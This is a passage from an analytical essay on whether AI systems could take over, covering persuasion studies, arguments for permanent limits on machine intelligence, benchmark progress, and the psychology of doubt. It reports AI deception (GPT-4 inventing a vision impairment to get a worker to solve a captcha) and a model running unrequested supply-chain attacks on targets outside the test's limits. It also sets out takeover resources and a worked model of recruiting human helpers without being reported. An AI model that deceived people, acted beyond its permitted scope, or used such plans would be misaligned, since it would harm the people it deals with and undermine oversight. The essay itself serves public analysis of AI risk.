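Zangari and Marcuzzo think part of the problem is that language models process words as fragments of text and have little information about how the words sound. Models that process speech might be expected to do better. In *Words at Play* (2026), some of these models matched people on certain spoken-pun tasks but were far behind on others, such as inferring what the pun was. The comparison used only 60 examples for each stage of the test.

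The suspicion that models could seem to understand puns without really doing so was correct, at least for the models tested. Most of the models in the written test date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows that a model can do well on ordinary examples and fail when someone changes one word. The same weakness could matter in a takeover, because a machine that had learned how people usually behave might misjudge them in a crisis unlike anything in its training, and reveal what it was planning.

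### Knowing what people feel

Psychologists have standard tests of emotional understanding. A typical question describes someone in a situation, such as having a colleague take credit for their work, and asks what that person is likely to feel or what response would be helpful. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five of these tests to six language models. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

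These results are less impressive than they look. The questions put into words what a person in the room would have to notice from a face or an awkward silence. Some may also have appeared in the models' training text. Still, the models could work out from a description what someone would probably feel, and much of modern communication is text.

Knowing what others feel is different from feeling it with them. A swindler who tells a widow what she longs to hear understands her loneliness well enough to exploit it, and sharing her grief might even deter him. A takeover would require this kind of understanding, but whether it would also require sympathy depends on what taking over involves.

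### Hofstadter's chess program

People have been wrong before about what a task requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a chess program able to beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. If asked to play, it might answer, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by examining an enormous number of possible moves. People had reasonably supposed that a machine would need judgement, imagination and a sense of what an opponent is planning to beat the best human players, because those players rely on these qualities themselves.

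The computer scientist Ernest Davis writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could only produce the next chess move, though its moves were extraordinarily good. It couldn't learn or discuss poetry, or even answer the question "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter had correctly described how people play chess but wrongly concluded that this was the only way to play it well.

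Davis was writing after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it. Davis thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, and expected this ability to step back to remain immensely valuable even if a later program won. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter says, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He was unimpressed because its success explained nothing about how people play.

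A doubter could point out that chess has fixed rules and a board of 64 squares, while a takeover would happen in a world where people can change the rules, call for help or unplug the machine. A machine as narrow as Deep Blue could never manage it. So a takeover probably requires a wide range of abilities, and the remaining question is whether these must include humour and sympathy.

### What a takeover could draw on

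Nobody knows exactly which abilities a takeover would require, since none has happened. The table lists five things that would plausibly help.

| Resource | What it involves | Where humour or felt emotion might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Predicting how people and other machines will respond | Probably nowhere, if the machine predicts people well enough |
| Technical skill | Breaking into computers, designing weapons, running factories | Nowhere |
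| Coordination | Working with other machines and with human helpers | Possibly in keeping human helpers loyal |
| Money | Trading, selling services, fraud | In a few sales that depend on personal trust |
| Persuasion | Getting people to agree, help or look away | Possibly in winning trust, especially face to face |

A machine would not need all five equally. One with great technical skill might depend less on persuasion, and one with plenty of money could pay people to help instead of winning them over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through hundreds of other agents, so they did not have to charm their accomplices.

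Humour and sympathy matter least in gradual disempowerment. A company lets software choose its suppliers because the software is cheap and accurate, whether or not it has a sense of humour. People already rely on payment systems and search engines that have neither humour nor sympathy.

Persuasion seems the task most likely to require a feeling for people. If machines were bad at it, a doubter could reasonably argue that they would never get enough human help to seize power.

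### Machines against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging typed messages with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them. They didn't know which it was. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

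The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

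| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

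The reason for the AI's lead matters more to the doubters' argument than the size of the lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed. This version made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

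So the AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, and a feeling for people had little to do with it. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts, as the doubters would recommend. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

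In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose company had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to an AI gave about 21p more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings show that an AI can seem warm enough to persuade people to donate. They are weaker evidence that it understood people better, because people who have just been persuaded may think well of the persuader in every respect.

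### Why persuading strangers is not enough

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. To have lasting influence, a machine would probably have to keep talking to people, as chatbots that people use every day could do.

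The setting also suited the AI. Participants were paid and typically spent 14 minutes reading a stranger's messages, which few people would do for a political campaign. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than betraying an employer. Friends, politicians and experienced negotiators might have been harder to beat than debaters and canvassers, and all of them can meet people in person.

The doubter's strongest argument is probably about trust. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions help people trust one another because they are hard to fake. Someone who blushes when he lies, or who would plainly feel terrible about cheating a friend, can make promises that others believe. Someone who risks prison by joining a conspiracy has good reason to want that assurance, and a machine without feelings could not honestly give it.

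A machine without feelings could still get people to help it in other ways. People trust banks without believing that banks care about them, because laws and reputations give banks a reason to pay. A machine could pay in advance or build up a record of keeping small promises. It might also pretend to have feelings, or to be a person. Many of its helpers might not know what they were helping with, just as couriers don't know what is in every parcel. Real feelings therefore seem useful for winning deep loyalty but unnecessary for much of the human help that a takeover might involve.

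A machine that tries to persuade people also risks being reported, and charm would not remove that risk. Suppose a machine secretly approaches the staff of a data centre one at a time. Each person has a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing to help and a 1 in 50 chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. The machine has only a 1 in 5 chance of finding a helper before somebody reports it. If it were persuasive enough to double each person's chance of agreeing, its chance would rise to 1 in 3. If instead the staff were twice as likely to report it, its chance would fall to 1 in 9.

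## Arguments that machine intelligence has a permanent limit

Recent models struggle with altered puns, but later ones may not, so this weakness can't justify the claim that machine intelligence has a permanent limit. Some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have therefore looked for such a limit in computation itself or in the nature of the human mind.

An argument that machine intelligence has a permanent limit could show that no machine will ever match what people do, or only that no machine will do it exactly as the human mind does. Either way, the limit matters here only if taking over the world would require something the limit rules out.

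### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of a fixed list of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. For any such system that covers basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which is the opposite of G, and so it would contradict itself. A consistent system, meaning one that never contradicts itself, therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true. Adding G to the axioms only produces a larger system with an unprovable sentence of its own.

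The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In outline:

1. Whatever a computer can prove, some formal system can prove.
2. Every consistent system of this kind has a true sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore no computer can do everything a human mathematician can.

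Turing had answered the argument eleven years before Lucas published it. He agreed that every particular machine has such limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved human minds are free of them.

The third premise is doubtful. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. She may well know this for a short list of axioms, but nobody could check it for a program complicated enough to imitate a mathematician, and such a program might be inconsistent, since mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) calls the missing assumption the Infallibility Hypothesis, and agrees with Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman that no earlier theorem supported such claims without it.

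The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a human counterpart in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This does not show that other people are cleverer than he is.

If the argument worked, it would limit what machines can do, but only their ability to recognise certain very peculiar truths of arithmetic. A machine doesn't need that ability to break into a computer, run a company or deceive an official. The theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and a machine that guesses as people do, and is sometimes wrong, need not be consistent. Penrose went on to suggest that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, but most neuroscientists are unpersuaded.

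### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began with the many failures of existing programs. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Three years later, the chess program Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable translator.

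Dreyfus thought the trouble was that human intelligence involves kinds of thinking that programmers could not spell out. A chess player is vaguely aware of the whole board while she studies one corner of it. People notice which features of a problem matter, and they understand an ambiguous sentence without going through all its possible meanings. His argument, in short, was:

1. Intelligent action depends on skills and background knowledge that people cannot state as rules.
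2. A digital computer can use only what people have stated as rules.
3. Therefore digital computers cannot act intelligently, except in narrow areas.

His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) added that computers have no body, childhood or culture from which to pick up such knowledge.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking each item in turn. If the list is a million names in alphabetical order, a program can check the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the one it is looking for, and repeat, finding the name in about 20 checks.

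Papert also argued that knowing a limit exists is useless without knowing where it is. Some limits, such as being unable to draw a round square, apply to people as well as computers. When Dreyfus made specific claims, events often went against him. He doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which Papert called a routine engineering question. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the most advanced players. A chess program also beat Dreyfus himself while one of his papers was in press.

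Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's timetable, since a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. He was also right that people can't write down most of what they know, and training succeeded partly because it doesn't require them to. A language model can learn from its training text that wet floors are slippery, although no programmer entered the fact. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) recounts Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's suggestion that a better title for Dreyfus's book would have specified rule-based systems "without learning".

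A takeover would probably require much of the background knowledge Dreyfus had in mind, so his argument would matter if its second premise were still true. Bodily skill is less essential, at least at first, because a machine could rely on people for physical work. Dreyfus also stopped short of calling the limit permanent. He expected progress in the hardest areas to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype.

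### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith do say "never". Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, argue that a machine with human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They had set out the same core argument in numbered premises in the first edition, where Landgrebe and Smith (2022) compared such a machine to a perpetual motion machine and said that engineers could not even match a crow. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

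1. The only way to build a machine with human-level general intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can build a machine with human-level general intelligence.

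Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or a living cell. Its parts and their roles keep changing, energy from outside stops it from settling down, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but deny that anyone can turn those laws into usable predictions of what it will do, however fast computers become.

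The second premise conflates predicting one particular system with building another that behaves in the same general way. To see the difference, take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and then jumps about with no obvious pattern. An error of one billionth in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so after about thirty steps a forecast is worthless. But anyone who just wants a sequence that jumps about in the same manner can start from almost any number and get one. Building an intelligent machine is the second kind of task, since the machine doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do on a given day.

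Landgrebe and Smith could reply that nobody knows the rule the brain follows, unlike the rule in this example. Training is meant to get around that by finding a workable rule from examples. They argue that training must fail for conversation because human dialogue varies too much for anyone to collect a representative sample. In one of their illustrations, which Fjelland repeats, the right length of a pause depends on many things, including whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or in an argument between Parisian intellectuals.

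This part of their case makes a testable prediction, which has not done well so far. The first edition came out in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. Chatbots now hold long conversations on subjects and combinations of subjects that their training text cannot all have contained. The second edition still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". The word "master" makes that claim easier to defend, since chatbots make mistakes that no competent speaker would, but the argument was supposed to show that the whole approach could not work.

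Another weakness of the first premise is that people deal with complex systems, such as storms and stock markets, by using rough and often mistaken approximations. If that counts as coping, a machine could cope the same way without a perfect model, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either. So the argument is a strong reason to doubt that a particular person's mind could be copied into a computer, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine could match what people can do.

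Landgrebe and Smith connect their conclusion to a takeover. They argue that runaway self-improvement would at first require a machine to persuade people to help it with a series of very complicated goals, and that only a machine with general intelligence could do so. The experiments in which language models out-persuaded champion debaters are evidence against the claim that this requires general intelligence, although persuading someone in a fourteen-minute conversation is much easier than getting people to help with such goals. Fjelland accepts that general intelligence is impossible for computers but still rejects the title of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He doubts that machines will literally take over, but he expects reliance on them to damage people's own abilities, which he calls the "degeneration effect". This could happen without machines equaling the human mind, and it is one way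 gradual disempowerment could begin.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that human-like machines may be possible in principle but claims to have proved that creating them is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Suppose a problem has 100 parts and a computer performs a billion steps a second. If the number of steps is the cube of the number of parts, the computer finishes in a thousandth of a second. If the number of steps doubles with every added part, it needs about 40 trillion years, and a faster computer hardly helps.

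The proof imagines an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. From these she must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves fittingly a little more often than a random choice would. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set that would be fitting in situation *s*, the program *A* has to satisfy

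Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε

The fraction is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be fitting, it is 5%. The ε is a small margin added to that rate. This is a very low standard, so a proof that no feasible method could reach it would show a severe limit on what such methods can do.

Van Rooij and colleagues link this task to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and must decide whether some short program always gives the right answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Theorists have strong reasons to think that no fast method can tell which. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method of learning human behaviour could, because one could feed it the examples and check whether the program it found beat a coin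 toss. They conclude that no fast method of learning human behaviour exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the last step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, including a secret code designed to look random. Human behaviour is just one source, and it is full of patterns. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of the game. A method could therefore learn a great deal about people and still fail completely on the codes.

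Patterns can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose each situation consists of the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, so there are about a million possible situations. If the right response to each is arbitrary, a learner has to see nearly all of them. But if the response depends on just one of the questions, there are only 40 possible rules (for each question, the response either matches the answer or reverses it). Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so ten examples will usually leave only the right one.

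Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well with photographs in place of human behaviour. It would show that computers cannot learn to recognise objects in pictures, which they have done well since 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. Some human behaviour, such as encrypting a message, does resemble a code. But people generally encrypt messages with pen and paper, and a record that included their working would be much easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. He says he hasn't proved the opposite either, so human behaviour may still be too hard to learn in full.

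A valid proof would have been the most damaging of these arguments, because it would have ruled out matching human behaviour as well as copying the mind. But it would have applied only to machines that learn from examples of what people do. Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against itself, and a machine might acquire dangerous skills in a similar way without being human-like in general.

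### One quantity or many abilities

The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan takes a less technical route in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He says that calling something intelligent is a subjective judgement, like calling it beautiful. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who in 1983 proposed that people have several intelligences, including linguistic, spatial and musical ones. On this view:

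1. A machine could exceed human intelligence only if intelligence were a single measurable quantity.
2. Intelligence is a collection of different abilities, some of which nobody can measure.
3. Therefore it makes no sense to fear machines that exceed human intelligence.

Psychologists still argue about Gardner's theory, partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The reply doesn't depend on whether the theory is right. Athletic ability isn't a single quantity either, and there is no good answer to whether a sprinter is more athletic than a weightlifter, but a team can still lose every event. A reader made much the same point in a comment on the essay, asking what the definition had to do with machines that were plainly getting better at programming, mathematics and many other tasks.

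Kaplan's point about tests is stronger. A program that passes the bar exam may be a poor lawyer, because lawyers' work isn't answering exam questions. He also argues that self-improvement can't go on forever. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth, but the page will never arrive before the user asks for it. He must be right about that, but Papert's question about where the limit lies applies here too, since a browser that takes a tenth of a second is already much faster than any librarian. Kaplan's argument rules out a single ranking of minds and endless improvement, but machines might still match human abilities or surpass them one by one, and a takeover would require only enough of the relevant abilities.

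### How quickly machines passed hard tests

None of the five arguments shows where machines will stop, so their record so far matters more. François Chollet, a computer scientist who dismisses the idea of an "intelligence explosion", devised the ARC tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems rather than how much it has stored. People can solve every environment in the third version. When it appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

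On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% running in different software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working notes. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest FrontierMath problems was about 5%, though Epoch AI had not yet corrected the set. Astra has since come close to full marks on those problems.

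METR's estimates of the length of task that a model completes half the time have the advantage of using a unit that people understand.

| Model | Date | Time the task takes a skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

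The first two figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the third from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Most of its tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, so "12 hours" does not mean that a model can replace an office worker for a day and a half.

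The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can attack simulated computer networks. It found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real targets rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that nobody had asked for the attack and that its targets were outside the limits of the exercise. A simulation is easier to attack than a company with alert defenders, and in most runs the model made no such attack. Still, this ability could help in a takeover, unlike recognising Gödel's sentences or judging how long to pause at a dinner.

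### What machines still do badly

Reliability over long tasks is probably the most important remaining weakness. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour of work, and completes half of all 12-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/12. It would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes, but only about once in a thousand attempts on a project of 120 hours, or three working weeks. Real agents can do better than this by checking their work and repairing mistakes. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

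Physical work is another weakness. Robots do well in factories that engineers have arranged around them, but much less well in ordinary houses, where the layout varies from one to the next. Developers can train a language model on trillions of written words, but nobody has a comparable record of how physical tasks feel, such as tightening a rusty bolt.

Open-ended research is harder to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and the authors may have been especially strict about work on their own subject. Still, the result fits the view of the writer Erik Larson, whose 2021 book Landgrebe and Smith discuss. Larson argued that human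 intelligence depends on abduction, the ability to guess which explanation is worth pursuing, and that nobody knew how to program it.

Yann LeCun, who has left Meta to develop a different kind of AI, thinks that language models will not overcome such weaknesses. He calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His two main reasons have long been that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and that a model which writes one word at a time can go wrong at any word and never recover. If each word carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of an error the model could not recover from, only about 14% of 2,000-word answers would avoid such an error.

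The second reason looks weaker than it once did. Models now correct their own mistakes, and they could not complete tasks lasting hours if errors built up that fast. The first reason may explain why software has advanced so much faster than robots. But LeCun objects only to language models. He expects machines that learn how the physical world works to succeed where language models fail, so his argument doesn't show that no machine ever will.

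### Why "not yet" does not mean "never"

A machine may fail at a task today because the model is too small or was trained the wrong way, because its whole design is unsuitable, or because no computer can do the task. Only the last reason would justify saying that machines will never do it, and watching a machine fail doesn't show which reason applies. Dreyfus saw real failures in chess and translation and attributed them to the nature of digital computers, which now do both well.

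It is equally mistaken to argue that machines will pass the remaining tests because they have passed so many already. LeCun made this point in 2015, in a remark that Landgrebe and Smith quote. Growth that slows as it nears a ceiling follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, and the first part of a sigmoid "looks a lot like an exponential". The table compares a hypothetical ability that doubles every year with one that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000.

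| Year | Doubling without limit | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two differ by only 3%, which is less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI, so someone looking at those years could not tell whether growth was about to slow. Money, electricity or useful training data could run short, and a shortage of any one might hold machines at roughly their present level for decades.

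The table also shows why a ceiling alone would not rule out a takeover. If human ability is 100 on this scale, the ability with a ceiling passes it in the seventh year and ends up nearly ten times higher. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, another sceptic whom Landgrebe and Smith cite, expects diminishing returns and physical limits to prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence. In 2017 he also expected machines to reach the human level within 30 to 40 years.

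## Psychological and social reasons for doubt and for fear

People on both sides of this dispute often try to explain why their opponents believe what they do instead of answering their arguments. Those who fear a takeover say that doubters can't face an unpleasant prospect, and doubters say that the fearful have watched too many films. Either explanation could be true, but neither would settle whether a takeover can happen, because a belief held for a bad reason may still be correct.

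A speaker's motives matter more when people can't check his argument and have to take his word for it, as most people do with AI. But a reason to distrust him is only a reason to ignore what he says, not to believe the opposite.

### The wish to stay on top

Turing suspected that much of the resistance to intelligent machines was emotional. In a 1948 report, which Gonçalves quotes, he began his list of objections with people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought intellectuals were as prone to this as anyone, since "they have more to lose". In 1950 he called it the "heads in the sand" objection: thinking machines would be dreadful, so "let us hope and believe" that they are impossible. He wrote that people seldom say this openly but that it affects most people who think about the subject. He thought they needed consolation, perhaps in the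 transmigration of souls, more than refutation.

Hoping that something is false is not evidence that it is. But Turing offered no evidence that his opponents reasoned this way. He was also discussing whether machines could think, and a person can accept that they could while still doubting a takeover. Dread can also reduce doubt, since someone who keeps picturing a disaster may come to think it more likely.

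The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea at Stanford University. When the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go, the two noticed that people kept turning the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of these, such as using logic and language, and that the other ten, such as having desires, a sense of humour and relationships, were distinctively human. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division.

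The researchers then had about 800 other people read an article, half of them about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the others did. Simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Ratings of logic and the other shared attributes didn't fall, though the researchers had expected them to.

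Doubters often say machines lack humour and desire, which are both on the list of distinctive attributes. The experiments therefore suggest why such arguments might become more appealing as AI advances. But they measured what people consider essential to being human, not what people expect machines to do. Someone could think humour essential to humanity and still expect humourless machines to take over. The participants also may not have felt threatened, since reading about machines may simply have reminded them how people and machines differ. Santoro and Monin say in their summary for SPSP, an association of social psychologists, that they collected the data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use it regularly still react this way.

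### Thinking and feeling as separate things

People judge minds on more than one quality. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked more than 2,000 people to compare pairs of characters on 18 mental capacities. The 13 characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. The capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers called experience (such as pain, fear, joy and desire) and agency (such as planning, memory and self-control). People credited the robot with a moderate amount of agency but almost no experience.

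This pattern fits the argument that machines would never want power. If people associate planning with thought and desire with feeling, a machine that plans brilliantly and wants nothing will seem natural to them. But the same participants rated God very high in agency and low in experience, so they could evidently imagine a being with great power and little capacity for hunger or fear.

Chatbots may be changing these intuitions. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), and about two thirds thought ChatGPT might be conscious to some degree. People who used it more often were more inclined to think so. Using it may have changed their minds, or people who already saw it as a companion may have used it more.

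*AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which social and emotional skills in machines led people to credit the machines with a humanlike mind, though generally less of one than a person has. Seeing machines as more human also made people see human employees as less human. Intuitions about which machines can feel therefore depend partly on how sociable a machine seems, so these intuitions are weak evidence for either side.

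### Films, marketing and trust in insiders

Some doubters attribute other people's fear of AI to fiction and marketing. An October 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect traces the fear to a long line of stories, including *Frankenstein*, *Erewhon*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* (in which manufactured workers wipe out humanity) and the *Terminator* films. It argues that AI companies have exploited these stories to present their founders as geniuses whose inventions most people can't understand. On this view, people who predict doom are advertising AI's power, as are those who promise wonders.

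The essay also criticizes journalists for deferring to insiders. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that this figure was not unreasonable, and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender objects that in such coverage journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and ignore the industry's critics.

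She has a point, because building a model teaches someone a good deal about models but not much about how governments, armies and billions of users will respond to them. The Prospect essay says that AI already causes serious harm, including lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies, and raises the concern that talk of extinction distracts people from this. That concern is about priorities, and the essay itself says that the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed, not about the probabilities. It therefore gives little reason to think any particular probability is wrong.

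Science fiction may also produce as much doubt as fear. Someone whose idea of a takeover comes from *The Terminator* can easily dismiss it as silly, and may not recognise a gradual loss of influence as the same kind of problem. Few of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities survey blamed science fiction for the fear of a takeover.

### The story of GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best evidence of exaggeration comes from one much-repeated story. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that GPT-4 had tricked a person into solving a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The science magazine Nautilus compared his version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR.

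| Harari's version | The transcripts, according to Nautilus |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzle, so it went online to hire a human | Researchers had told it to hire one |
| It found the hiring website, TaskRabbit, by itself | Researchers told it that it had an account there, and gave it a false name and a credit card |
| It dealt with the worker alone | Researchers dealt with the worker on its behalf and prompted it when it lost track of the task |
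| It claimed to have a vision impairment | It did make up this excuse |

Harari's account overstated the model's independence, but it closely followed the one in OpenAI's system card, a document describing a model's training, tests and failures. That account had already left out the prompts and the human help. Nautilus suggests that OpenAI may have seen a frightening story as free advertising. That is possible, but the omissions could also have come from careless summarizing.

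The excuse about poor eyesight is all that remains of the original story. Nautilus plays it down on the grounds that chatbots produce plausible text and blind people's trouble with captchas is a common subject online. This may explain where the lie came from, but the lie still worked on the person who heard it. The test showed that GPT-4 could deceive someone when people set up the situation, but gave no evidence that GPT-4 would have planned the deception by itself.

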